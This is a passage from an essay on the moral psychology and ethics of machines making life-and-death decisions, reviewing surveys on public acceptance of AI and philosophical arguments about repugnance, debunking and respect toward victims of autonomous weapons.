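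*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments about end-of-life care. Participants approved less of a decision to withdraw life support when an AI doctor made it than when a human doctor did. The difference disappeared when the decision was to continue life support. As with Gubrud's homing missile, people seem to object less to a machine that spares a life than to one that ends it.

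In these experiments, the difference remained when the AI only recommended withdrawing life support, so keeping the machine in an advisory role, which most people chose in Bigman and Gray's Study 7, may not always remove the objection. The difference disappeared in cases of active euthanasia, such as a lethal injection at the patient's request. If the request explains this, people object partly to a machine imposing death on somebody. That objection would apply to autonomous weapons but not to assisted suicide.

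A robot's appearance also seems to affect how people judge its moral decisions. In *Moral Uncanny Valley*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) showed people identical moral choices made by a human and by robots of different designs. People judged the choices as less moral when an eerily human-looking robot made them than when a person or an obviously mechanical robot did. Since a robot's looks have no obvious bearing on whether its choice is right, this is some of the clearest evidence for the sceptical view that the reaction is partly a by-product of how people respond to strange-looking things. An eerily human appearance can't explain much of Bigman and Gray's results, because CompNet looked like a supercomputer and scored lower than anything else they tested.

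### Familiarity

If people recoil from machine decisions because of their novelty, the reaction should fade with experience. Kramer, Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When do people want AI to make decisions?*, found that people's preferences about letting a computer make a decision depended on whether they had already come across computers making that kind of decision. Some of the paper's experimental attempts to imitate such exposure made people more willing to let a computer decide.

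In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 American adults, a sample that matched the population in sex, age and politics. Each participant rated 12 items from a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons received the lowest average rating, 1.31. Participants with more experience of AI tended to be more accepting overall, but the correlation was modest (0.22).

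Eriksson and colleagues also asked people about their experience of each use, and for nearly every use, those with experience were more accepting. For uses by organisations, such as employers and governments, the typical correlation was 0.21. This is interesting because people often don't choose whether an organisation uses AI on them. People with experience of a use also tended to see it as less unnatural, whereas in the polls that Sirgiovanni cites, familiarity did little to reduce unease about cloned food.

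However, a correlation can't show that experience causes acceptance. People who like AI are more likely to seek it out, and may be more likely to notice when an organisation uses it. Both the survey and the 2018 experiments also leave open how experience would affect attitudes to the most extreme uses, since hardly anyone has experience of an AI that launches missiles. People could warm to software that drafts their emails without warming to such an AI, and some uses may become more repugnant once people see what they involve.

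### Machines without motives

A lack of mind can also count in a machine's favour, since a computer that cannot feel compassion presumably cannot feel greed or contempt either. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, studied reactions to companies that discriminated against women in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, because they were less likely to see the algorithm as prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible.

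If people were mainly angry at whoever hands a moral decision to software, as Bridewell and colleagues suspect, delegation should have made them angrier at the company. Both findings can be true, since people might be angrier at a biased hiring algorithm than at faulty cruise control, and angrier still at a biased manager. But the finding about outrage is a reason for caution in treating strong feeling as a guide, because a woman denied a job by a biased program is no better off than one denied it by a biased manager, even though her case provokes less anger.

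Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found that people sometimes prefer the machine. They distinguish moral decisions from moral compliance, which means upholding rules that someone else has set. In their first study, participants read about an athletic shoe company that wanted to keep its factories ethical. Either an AI called Evalu8 or a company executive checked the factories. Both had completed the same ethics training and did the same work. Participants were somewhat more willing to buy the shoes when the AI did the checking, averaging 4.88 out of 7 against 4.53.

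The preference for the AI appeared again among 396 Australian undergraduates who read about a company that made either milk or T-shirts. It was much larger in a study of 299 people about a bank. The researchers combined participants' willingness to use the bank with their answers to questions, adapted from Bigman and Gray, about whether the AI's or executive's role was appropriate. The AI averaged 5.24 and the human 4.21. Participants also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02 versus 4.36), and a mediation analysis linked this lower suspicion to their preference.

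In a later study, Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. Even then, participants attributed weaker ulterior motives to the AI (4.84) than to the human (5.34). They seem reluctant to think of a machine as corrupt even when told it has behaved corruptly. This reluctance would be a mistake if a company had trained the AI to favour profit.

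The scenarios favored the AI. Participants read that the company paid its executives according to profit, so the alternative to the AI was a person with a reason to cheat. They were also choosing shoes and banks, and nobody's life or freedom depended on the answer. Still, the studies show that people do not object to machines in every moral role.

Calling an autonomous weapon a compliance agent hides the part of its task that people object to when the rules leave room for judgment. CompNet, for example, had to decide whether killing a terrorist was worth the risk to people nearby, and no rule settled that question. An army could still use the label, arguing that humans set the rules of engagement and the machine merely applies them, and Leveringhaus's distinction between macro-choice and micro-choice might seem to support that argument.

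### Jobs that people want to keep human

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure moral repugnance directly. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the school's AI Institute, describes their survey of 2,357 American adults, who rated a sample of 940 occupations. Participants first said whether AI with its current capabilities should help with a job or take it over. When they then imagined an AI that did the job better than humans and at a lower cost, the share of occupations in which most people supported automation rose from 30% to 58%.

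Friis and Riley distinguish outcome-dependent from principled opposition, in slightly different words. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) give more detail in *Morally Repugnant AI?* on how they measured principled opposition. Participants answered seven items on a scale from 1 to 7, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines" and one about whether they would feel betrayed to find AI in the job. An occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate if its average score was reliably above the midpoint of 4. According to Downes and colleagues, about 12% of occupations stayed off-limits however capable the AI was.

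The protected jobs include clergy, childcare workers and therapists, who don't normally decide whether somebody dies or loses their freedom. If people feel repugnance at a robot priest, the feeling can't be specific to machines that decide people's fate. It may come from a broader attachment to human contact, which would explain objections to an AI therapist but not to an AI that orders a drone strike. The word "repugnance" may therefore cover at least two different objections.

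The survey is also less decisive than it looks about whether people object on principle. A person who believes that a machine cannot minister to the dying cannot easily imagine one that does so better than a priest, so when they reject it, they may be rejecting the premise that such a machine could exist. Every participant rated the same job twice, first with today's AI and then with a superior one, which encourages them to raise their rating. Some of those who didn't may have been thinking of the people who would lose their jobs, since the imagined AI was much cheaper as well as better.

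The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists fraud examiners among the jobs in which AI may be capable but people reject it. This seems at odds with the work on compliance, because fraud examiners enforce existing rules against dishonest people, and participants preferred Evalu8 for similar work. Perhaps trust depends as much on whom people compare the machine with as on the machine itself, and they trust it over an executive with a bonus at stake but not over a professional investigator.

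Eriksson and colleagues also examined what besides performance might explain how acceptable people find different uses of AI. Participants indicated whether each use was risky, dishonest, unnatural or beneficial to someone, and whether it reduced accountability. Together, these five qualities predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability between uses, while risk and benefit alone predicted 70%.

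For uses by organisations, the model predicts that a use that everyone calls unnatural will score 2.6 points lower on the seven-point scale than one that nobody calls unnatural, if the other four qualities are equal. For nuclear weapons, 94% of participants thought the use was risky and 62% thought it was unnatural. Given the model's weights, perceived unnaturalness therefore lowers the score for nuclear weapons by about 1.6 points, slightly more than perceived risk does.

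This looks like evidence for something close to the yuck factor, but "unnatural" is a vague word. Participants might tick it because the idea gives them the creeps, because they think such decisions belong to humans, or because they already dislike the use and the word is on the list. Eriksson and colleagues tested for the last possibility by averaging the views of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five qualities then predicted only 47% of the variation. That is still a lot, but some of the original figure probably came from people ticking negative words for uses they had already decided were bad.

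### Imagined machines and paid respondents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading short stories about imaginary machines. The drone study involved no real deaths, and participants could not check whether HealthComp really succeeded 95% of the time, so they may have doubted it without saying so. Decisions by people with something to lose would be better evidence. Bigman and Gray mention that Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found a preference for delegating to humans in economic games, where choices have consequences, but much less is at stake in such games than in a decision about a prison sentence.

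The participants were also bystanders. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that a parent might feel differently about a machine deciding on their own child's operation, but they don't know whether the parent would object more or less. A prisoner who expects the parole board to be prejudiced may prefer CompNet, for the same reason that shoppers preferred Evalu8 to an executive with a bonus. These studies rarely surveyed people whose own fate was at stake, though those people may have the most to say about who should decide it.

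Online samples have further problems. Most participants live in English-speaking countries, and Bigman and Gray suggest that people in Japan, who may be more used to robots, could be more accepting. Many participants also read carelessly. In the second version of Study 9, 73 of 482 people failed questions about what they had read. Bigman and Gray excluded them, as announced in advance, but those who passed may not have thought very hard either. Surveys on weapons, courtroom experiments and vignettes about forced medication share many of these limits.

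The most important missing comparison is with decisions that aren't moral. Bigman and Gray did not test whether people also prefer a human to forecast the weather or manage a warehouse, and they accept that the aversion might extend to such cases. Without that comparison, their results can't separate a moral objection from ordinary algorithm aversion. Ratings differed widely across the 100 uses of AI in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, which suggests that the kind of decision matters a great deal. But they asked only about AI, and people would presumably rate some of these uses poorly with humans in charge as well. For example, control of nuclear weapons was rated 1.31 for AI and might not be rated much higher for a general.

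Machines have also changed since 2018, when few people had ever had a conversation with one. In the 2025 survey, thanking an AI assistant and apologising to one were among the five uses people had the most experience with. If a perceived lack of mind causes the aversion, the aversion should weaken as machines come to seem more thoughtful. But people can be polite to a machine without believing that it feels anything. Participants in the same survey found it fairly acceptable, at 5.24 out of 7, to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the drone study with a current AI system instead of CompNet, and to ask participants how much mind they see in it and whether they would let it fire.

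## When a feeling of repugnance is evidence of a wrong

After British scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, the prospect of human cloning revolted many people who could not say what was wrong with it. The bioethicist Leon Kass thought they did not have to. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, he concedes that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, but he claims that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully ..." (Kass, 1998).

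Kass supports this with examples such as cannibalism, mutilating a corpse, and consensual incest between a father and daughter. He doubts that any argument can fully match the horror of these acts, but he denies that this makes the horror suspect. He distrusts people who explain the wrong of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding. An incestuous couple who couldn't have children would run no such risk, but most people would still condemn them.

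Kass says that people may be right about things they can't explain. He also makes the stronger claim that widespread horror is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning evidence that stands until someone answers it. He puts the whole burden of argument on those who would dismiss it as timidity or superstition. If he is right, a government that wants autonomous weapons has to show that they are acceptable, and their opponents don't have to prove anything. But horror could be weak evidence, in which case a modest consideration on the other side, such as a few lives saved, might outweigh it.

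Kass thinks people can put part of the wisdom of repugnance into words, and he also offers ordinary arguments against cloning. For example, a cloned child can't consent to so risky an experiment, and other people would always compare the child with someone who has already lived. Anyone can assess these arguments without sharing his revulsion. Opponents of autonomous weapons likewise have arguments about responsibility and arms races. The feeling matters as evidence mainly for someone who has heard those arguments and finds that none of them quite explains what is wrong with the desert strike, but is still sure that it is wrong.

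### Judging without a reason

Psychologists call this state moral dumbfounding. In the best-known studies, which May describes, Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues asked people about taboo acts that seemed to harm nobody, such as eating a dog that was already dead. Participants who condemned the act usually cited some harm, and the interviewer reminded them that the story contained no such harm. Many were still confident that the act was wrong but could not say why. Haidt concludes that people usually make moral judgments by feeling and look for reasons afterwards.

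The studies are weaker evidence about disgust than they seem. The researchers asked only how much the acts "bothered" participants, who might have been angry or sad about the dog. Participants may also have doubted that the acts were harmless. A person who says "but they might get ill" has a reason for objecting, even if the interviewer has said that nobody gets ill.

Being unable to explain a judgment does not make it wrong. May compares moral judgment with grammar. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" strikes English speakers as grammatical, though few could explain why. They have learned rules they cannot state. Perhaps people who recoil from the desert strike have likewise learned a moral rule they cannot state.

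But intuitions about grammar can also mislead. "The salmon that the man that the dog chased smoked fell" sounds ungrammatical to almost everyone, yet many linguists think it breaks no rule and sounds wrong because it overloads the listener's memory. Speakers can't tell by introspection whether a sentence violates the grammar or only strains their memory, because it sounds bad either way. Someone who is dumbfounded by the desert strike likewise can't tell whether they are responding to a real moral difference or to something unsettling about the thought of a machine choosing its victims.

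An interviewer could learn more about a person's objection by changing the story. If the objection disappears when a general accepts full legal responsibility for everything the weapon does, then it was about responsibility, although the person could not say so. If it survives this and every other change that leaves the machine in charge, the interview alone can't determine whether it is the inarticulate wisdom that Kass describes or a quirk.

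### The record of disgust

Many critics think disgust has too poor a record to deserve this much trust. Clark and Fessler (2015), in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*, set out the case against it before replying to that case. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that disgust should play no positive part in moral and legal judgment, though she allows one for anger. Another philosopher, Daniel Kelly, argues that disgust has a "hair trigger". This makes sense in a defence against disease, since refusing a wholesome meal does much less harm than eating a poisonous one, but a moral sense with so many false alarms will condemn innocent people. Kelly also thinks that disgust leads too easily from condemning people to demonizing and dehumanizing them, even in a good cause.

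The psychologist Paul Bloom compares moral judgments based on disgust to a coin toss. He thinks that if humans lost the capacity for moral disgust, society would change very little, and only for the better. Disgust has helped motivate genocide and the persecution of sexual minorities, and it once helped support American laws against interracial marriage.

Clark and Fessler reply that critics of disgust have been selective. People also feel disgust at hypocrisy, betrayal and racism, and the old laws against interracial marriage are now themselves a source of disgust. Other emotions contribute to atrocities too. Clark and Fessler also say that scholars' ranking of emotions is circular. Scholars prefer anger to disgust partly because anger goes with guilt and disgust with shame, but one of their main complaints about shame is its close ties to anger.

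This defence doesn't support Kass's argument, and Clark and Fessler don't intend it to, because they think disgust can support any norm, good or bad. A person who shows disgust tells others that they take a norm seriously, which helps enforce it, but the norm may be only a local custom that feels like a self-evident truth. Kass, for instance, appeals to the natural structure of the family, but most human societies have allowed a man to have several wives. If Clark and Fessler are right, disgust could help uphold a ban on autonomous weapons once people had established that the weapons were wrong, but it couldn't help them establish that.

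The critics' objections also apply less well to disgust at machines than to disgust at people. Kelly's worry about dehumanization has little force when people are disgusted by a missile launcher, although their disgust could spread to the engineers who built it and the soldiers who serve beside it. If the reaction is mostly anger, as some evidence suggests, Nussbaum's objection does not apply, but opponents of autonomous weapons would then have to defend the reliability of anger instead.

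Symons writes in *Moral disgust* that few ethicists now accept Kass's theory. The hygiene researcher Valerie Curtis thinks people should listen to some of their moral disgust but overrule it when it is directed at outsiders. Her view is sensible, but it gives no guidance about disgust at machines, which are outsiders only in a loose sense.

### How much a reaction could prove

Bloom's coin toss suggests a way to make the dispute precise. Imagine 200 new practices, of which 100 are wrong and 100 are innocent, so that one picked at random has a 50% chance of being wrong. Now suppose that people feel repugnance at 80 of the wrong practices and 60 of the innocent ones. Of the 140 practices they find repugnant, 80 are wrong, so the chance that a repugnant practice is wrong is 80/140, or about 57%, only slightly more than the 50% for one picked at random.

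If people instead feel repugnance at only 20 of the innocent practices, they feel it at 100 practices, 80 of which are wrong, so the chance that a practice they find repugnant is wrong rises to 80%. People recoil from 80% of the wrong practices in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often they recoil from innocent ones.

The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone may have good reason to think, before considering any feelings of repugnance, that only one in ten practices of this kind is wrong. The table gives the results for both starting probabilities, assuming that people feel repugnance at 80% of wrong practices.

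| Share of innocent practices that people find repugnant | Chance of wrong, starting from 50% | Chance of wrong, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 57% | 13% |
| 20% | 80% | 31% |

The top row is Bloom's coin toss, where people recoil from innocent and wrong practices equally often and so learn nothing from recoiling.

All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters that neither side of the debate has shown how often people recoil from innocent things. Kass's list of horrors shows only that people recoil from many things that are wrong. The critics' list of persecuted minorities shows that people also recoil from innocent things, and that this does terrible damage, but not how common it is. Nobody has measured the rate, and measuring it would require an agreed list of which practices are wrong.

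If repugnance is evidence of a wrong, its absence is evidence of innocence. Suppose again that people recoil from 80 of 100 wrong practices and 60 of 100 innocent ones. That leaves 20 wrong practices and 40 innocent ones that don't bother them, so the chance that one of these is wrong is only 33%. In this example, calm lowers the probability of a wrong from 50% to 33%, while horror raises it only to 57%. Anyone who cites horror at autonomous weapons as evidence of a wrong must therefore also count people's relative calm about Leveringhaus's gunner, whose shell kills without anybody picking the victim, as evidence of innocence.

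A large number of people recoiling can make up for the weakness of each reaction as evidence, but only if the reactions are independent. With the less reliable rates, one person's repugnance raises the chance that the act is wrong from 50% to 57%, and a second person's independent repugnance would raise it to 64%. But if both people recoil because they grew up with the same films about murderous robots, the second reaction adds nothing to the first. The philosopher Derek Parfit makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011). If everyone would have an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it is justified. So the "almost universal repugnance" that Gubrud hoped to turn into a treaty is stronger or weaker evidence depending on what causes it.

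### The debunking argument

A debunking argument is an objection to a belief based on what caused it. Kahane gives the example of someone who flips a coin to decide what to believe. Once she knows she formed her belief this way, she can't justifiably keep it, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was. Kahane calls such a process "off track". A more familiar example is a doting mother who would admire her son's actions just as much if he did the opposite.

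Applied to machines that decide to kill, the argument runs as follows.

1. People believe that it is wrong for machines to decide who dies because the idea repels them, and some process, such as unease at unfamiliar things, causes the repulsion.
2. That process would cause the same repulsion whether or not it was wrong for machines to decide.
3. Nothing else supports the belief.
4. So people who learn all this are no longer justified in holding the belief.

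In recent ethics, arguments of this kind follow the model of work on runaway trolleys by psychologist Joshua Greene and philosopher Peter Singer. *Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) describes the two standard cases. In one, a trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people say the bystander should throw the switch. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people say this is wrong.

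Greene suspected that the idea of pushing a man to his death sets off an emotional alarm that the idea of throwing a switch doesn't. He scanned people's brains while they judged such cases. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the case involved direct personal violence. People who approved of the violence took longer to answer than those who condemned it, as if they first had to overcome the alarm. Singer cautions that these results were preliminary and based on limited data.

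Greene argues that humans evolved a strong reaction against hands-on violence because it was a danger for a very long time, while killing at a distance is too recent to have produced one. Singer concludes that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or became possible only recently. In his newspaper column *Should we trust our moral intuitions*, Singer (2007) adds that blowing people up with bombs is no better than clubbing them to death.

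Singer's principle applies easily to machines. If the age of a method of killing is irrelevant, the novelty of autonomous weapons can't make them worse than clubs or artillery. Greene's explanation doesn't apply, because a strike by an autonomous weapon and a strike that a commander orders over a video feed are both about as far from hands-on violence as killing can get. An aversion to hands-on violence should be fairly weak in both cases, so it can't explain why people mind the autonomous weapon more. Hauskeller (2015) doubts the explanation even for the footbridge case, since he sees no purpose that a reluctance to kill strangers could have served 50,000 years ago.

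### Is the cause off track?

To debunk the belief about machines, someone has to find another cause for it, one that has no bearing on whether the belief is true and leaves no room for anything that responds to the truth. Finding an irrelevant factor somewhere in the belief's history isn't enough. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this casts no doubt on the theory of relativity.

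The experiments on machine decisions have not found a cause like that. An eerily human face, for example, can't explain the objections to CompNet, which had no face. Several causes probably contribute, in proportions that differ from person to person. Kahane allows for this when he considers beliefs that evolution only partly explains, which should lose support in proportion to evolution's influence. If a quarter of someone's repugnance comes from the robot's glassy eyes, they should discount that quarter and keep the rest.

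If people feel repugnance because they already judge the machine's decision wrong, explaining the feeling does not debunk the judgment. To debunk the judgment, one would also have to explain it, and that explanation may need to mention moral reasons. According to *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017), it would be misleading to explain competent mathematical beliefs only by scientifically accessible causes. An account of why a mathematician believes a theorem should include that she followed the proof. If there are moral truths and people sometimes recognise them, an account of moral beliefs that omitted this recognition would be just as incomplete.

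The debunker's best explanations for the repugnance are the weapon's unfamiliarity and appearance, because both can change while everything that seems to matter about a killing stays the same. An army could paint the weapon, give it a friendlier shape or wait 20 years for people to get used to it, and the weapon would still kill the three soldiers in the desert. Unfamiliarity is a reason for caution when nobody knows how a new machine will fail, but that worry is about outcomes, and the desert case assumes that the weapon performs as well as the commander.

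Old stories about robots are another plausible source of this repugnance. Singer notes that people who have stopped believing in Christianity may keep moral intuitions they learned from Christian parents and teachers. Similarly, someone who knows that *The Terminator* is fiction might keep a horror of armed robots they learned from it.

Bigman and Gray's results suggest that people object to machine decisions partly because they see machines as having no mind, and so no understanding or feeling. Even if this is the whole cause of the repugnance, anyone who wants to debunk it must still show that it doesn't matter morally whether whoever decides a person's death understands what death is.

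Suppose a judge cannot read the law or the evidence. She matches the shapes of the letters in each file against a chart, which always gives the sentence that a wise judge would have passed. Some people would say that the prisoners have no complaint, since every sentence is correct, while others would say that she has wronged them because nobody considered their cases. An experiment can show which feature of the judge provokes people, but it can't settle this moral disagreement. If the second group is right, people who recoil from a mindless machine are recoiling from something really wrong with it. A vindicating argument is meant to show that people are reacting to a real moral reason. One such argument is that killing by machine fails to respect its victims.

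The debunker can still grant that mind matters but argue that people aren't good at detecting it. HealthComp's expressive voice, for example, led participants to attribute more feeling to it, though a voice can't give a computer feelings. People's reactions may therefore depend on the voice rather than on whether the machine has a mind. This objection is serious for machines designed to charm people. It is less serious for a weapon that doesn't speak, because nearly everyone thinks such a weapon has no feelings, and they are probably right.

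A more modest argument applies to anyone who compares the two desert strikes directly. Butterfill, in *Lecture 06*, quotes the philosophers Kumar and Campbell, who suggest that experiments can show that we respond differently to two similar cases for reasons that don't justify the difference. We should then stop drawing a moral distinction between the cases. If people prefer the commander only because he looks familiar, they should judge the two strikes alike. But the argument doesn't settle whether they should become calmer about the weapon or more appalled by the commander.

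### Whether other reasons support the belief

Opponents of autonomous weapons will reject the premise that nothing else supports their belief, since they have offered many reasons for it. But Greene argues in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* that people routinely invent explanations for reactions whose real causes they don't know. He describes an experiment on a patient whose brain halves had been surgically disconnected. Researchers showed a snow scene to the right half and a chicken claw to the left. The patient's left hand, which the right half controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. The left half, which controls speech, had seen only the claw, so when researchers asked about his choice, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

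Greene thinks that much moral philosophy is rationalization, in which philosophers feel an emotional alarm against an act and then construct theories of rights and duties to make sense of it. He offers a test for catching a rationalizer without refuting any of their reasons. In his example, Alice goes on many dates and explains her preferences by wit, charm and kindness, but she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody shorter. Her explanation is a rationalization, because height predicts her choices and has little to do with the reasons she gives.

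The test would also work on opponents of autonomous weapons. Suppose a man says he objects because nobody will be held responsible for the deaths, but he objects just as strongly after a general has accepted full responsibility for the weapon. If his objections depend mostly on whether the weapon looks like a robot, then lack of responsibility isn't his real reason for objecting.

Responsibility could still be a good reason to oppose the weapon. Kahane distinguishes whether a person's belief is justified from whether it could be justified. He also points out that an irrelevant cause may prompt someone to look for good reasons, which may then sustain the belief. A campaigner who first recoiled from a film robot and later studied the law of war is in this position, so assessing her case means examining her arguments.

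Debunking a moral intuition, by showing that its cause doesn't track moral truth, most threatens people who have no other reason for their view. If someone opposes autonomous weapons because they will start an arms race, the origin of their distaste hardly matters, since the prediction is true or false regardless. But someone who holds that killing by machine is wrong in itself has only the intuition to rely on. If it is debunked, Kahane would say, they have no more reason to look for another justification than anyone has to look for support for a random guess.

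### Debunking everything

Even a successful debunking only removes a reason to believe that machines should not decide who dies; it doesn't show that they may. Debunking can also apply to the opposite view. A manufacturer may believe that autonomous weapons are acceptable because he sells them, and self-interest is as unreliable a source of moral beliefs as a film.

Kahane's more serious objection concerns arguments that appeal to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever moral attitudes helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Darwin imagined that if humans had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce use this idea to challenge moral beliefs in general. If evolution explains our moral beliefs but doesn't track moral truth, then all those beliefs are in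 doubt.

An evolutionary argument strong enough to discredit the repugnance would not help anyone who wants to clear the way for autonomous weapons, because it would also discredit the main moral argument for them, which is that they might save lives. That argument depends on the belief that death and pain are bad. This belief is among the easiest to explain by evolution, because animals indifferent to death and pain would have been less likely to survive and reproduce.

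Singer thinks that evolution doesn't discredit impartial concern for everybody's welfare, since natural selection wouldn't favour such an attitude, and he attributes it to reason. Kahane answers with a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A visitor tells him that his backyard isn't special, and that if he should count any grass, he should count all of it. But if counting the grass in one yard is pointless, so is counting all the grass in the world. Likewise, if evolution discredits concern for one's own family, extending that concern to strangers doesn't justify it.

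One way to resist the general conclusion is to argue that moral beliefs differ too much between cultures for evolution to straightforwardly explain all of them, so perhaps it discredits only some. Kahane thinks this is possible, but warns that it would probably still discredit very many, and that utilitarianism would be unlikely to survive intact.

The argument also assumes that moral truths are independent of human attitudes. If our deepest concerns are the source of moral value, as some would hold, there is no independent truth for them to get wrong. On this view, repugnance at machines that kill could be part of what makes them wrong, provided that people would still feel it after learning the facts and thinking them through.

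A debunker can avoid all this by leaving evolution out. Most people already accept that a judge should not pass a sentence only because the defendant has an ugly face, and the same reasoning applies to a dislike of robots with glassy eyes. It relies on the moral judgment that looks are irrelevant to guilt, which no one has given a reason to doubt. This argument discredits the part of the repugnance that comes from appearance, but not the part that comes from the absence of anyone who understands what is happening, unless someone first shows that this absence is irrelevant too.

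### Repugnance that fades and repugnance that lasts

Horror at machine decisions might fade, as sceptics expect, just as horror at interracial marriage did, but fading wouldn't prove that the reaction was mistaken. Kass complains that people have become accustomed to test-tube babies and embryo manipulation, and quotes Dostoyevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that man gets used to everything. A soldier may vomit after his first killing and feel nothing after his tenth, but nobody concludes from this that killing is harmless.

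The significance of fading repugnance depends on why it fades. Americans came to accept interracial marriage partly because the claims about purity behind the old laws were false, and because others eventually heard the strong objections of the couples whom the laws forbade to marry. Repugnance at machines would deserve less trust if it faded among people who had studied how a weapon selects targets and had listened to those who live within its range. If it faded because armed drones had become a common sight, people's calm would mean no more than the soldier's. Eriksson and colleagues found that experience of AI correlates with acceptance of it, but this correlation can't distinguish acceptance that comes from study and listening from acceptance that comes from familiarity.

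Repugnance can last and still be unreliable. Horror at incest has endured, but an inherited aversion to inbreeding could make it endure even if some cases of incest were not wrong. Lasting repugnance is better evidence when it persists after its suspected causes are gone. If people still objected to the desert strike after autonomous weapons had become familiar and had a long record of accuracy, and after commanders had gone to prison when the weapons killed the wrong people, neither novelty nor fear of error could explain the objection.

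## Whether killing by machine fails to respect its victims

Perhaps people object to the desert strike because the weapon's killing lacks something the commander's has, usually said to be respect for the person killed. As Haiden (2025) notes in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, a 2015 report by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, described "an instinctual revulsion" against machines deciding to kill people. The report suggested that this revulsion might be a reaction to a violation of human dignity.

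It sounds odd to say that someone can respect people while killing them. Anyone who argues that killing by machine fails to respect its victims has to explain how the commander could have respected the three soldiers she killed, and why the weapon could not.

### Fighting an enemy as a person

The philosopher Thomas Nagel offers an explanation in *War and Massacre*, published in 1972, during the Vietnam War. He thinks hostility towards a person must respond to something about that person. If you disagree with a taxi driver about the fare, you may argue with him about it, but you shouldn't mock his accent or flatten his tyre, even if he behaves worse. Nagel thinks the same holds in war. If an enemy soldier is throwing grenades at your position, you may fire a machine gun at him, because you are responding to the threat he poses. You may not shoot his wife and children, who are standing nearby,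 to distract him, because they threaten nobody.

Nagel sees a general principle behind these examples, though he admits it is hard to state. Whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should show an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object. Otherwise violence becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". Nagel tentatively suggests asking what the attacker could say to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could say, "It's either you or me", but a torturer could not justify himself to a prisoner by explaining that he needs the names of the prisoner's friends.

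Sparrow applies Nagel's principle to weapons that choose their own targets. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Killing someone in war wrongs him unless somebody has decided that he should die because of something about him, such as the threat he poses.
2. An autonomous weapon can't decide this, because it has no attitude towards anyone.
3. The officer who launches the weapon doesn't decide it either, because she doesn't know whom the weapon will attack.
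4. So the victim dies without anybody having decided that he should, and this wrongs him even if he was a lawful target.

Even with better targeting, the decision would still be missing, so the argument would justify opposing such weapons in principle. The argument would also explain why the two desert strikes seem different. The commander looked at the vehicle and decided that the men inside should die, but whoever sent out the weapon had never seen them.

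*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, suggests that Sparrow may have misread Nagel. On their reading, Nagel cares mainly about how the attacker treats the victim. An attacker respects people by attacking them for something they chose to do, such as fighting, rather than for their ethnicity or for being in the wrong place. A weapon that attacks only fighters would meet this standard.

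Nagel's words support both readings. A weapon can't show an attitude to anyone, but nearly all his examples concern whether the attack is aimed at the right person and at what makes that person dangerous. An accurate weapon therefore meets the requirement that his examples support best, and fails only the requirement about attitude, which he found difficult to state.

### Killer or tool

Sparrow sees a difficulty in his own argument, because it treats the robot as the killer. If the robot does the killing, nobody stands in the right relation to the victim. But a robot that isn't a moral agent may be only a tool with which an officer kills, and then she does stand in that relation to the people it hits. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, and few people think using cruise missiles is disrespectful in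 itself.

Sparrow argues that the more the weapon's defenders praise its ability to make complex decisions without human help, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out the officer's intention. It might have just enough agency to come between her and the victim. However, he accepts that at least some of the weapons in early development probably have no agency at all.

Skerker and colleagues doubt that a weapon could have enough agency to come between the officer and the victim but too little to recognise the victim as a combatant. They argue that only a full moral agent could come between them, and that such an agent could itself provide that recognition.

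But something can interrupt a human decision without being able to make a proper one itself. Suppose a general gives a rifle to a seven-year-old, tells him to shoot enemy soldiers and leaves. The boy is not a full moral agent, but it would be strange to say that the general had chosen each person the boy shot. How far the human decision is interrupted depends on how much the human left open. An officer leaves little open when ordering a weapon to sink any warship in a stretch of sea, but almost everything when ordering it to find the insurgents in a town.

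Sparrow argues that even if the weapon is only a tool, sending a robot to kill is widely understood as an insult to the people it kills. This makes the objection depend on social convention.

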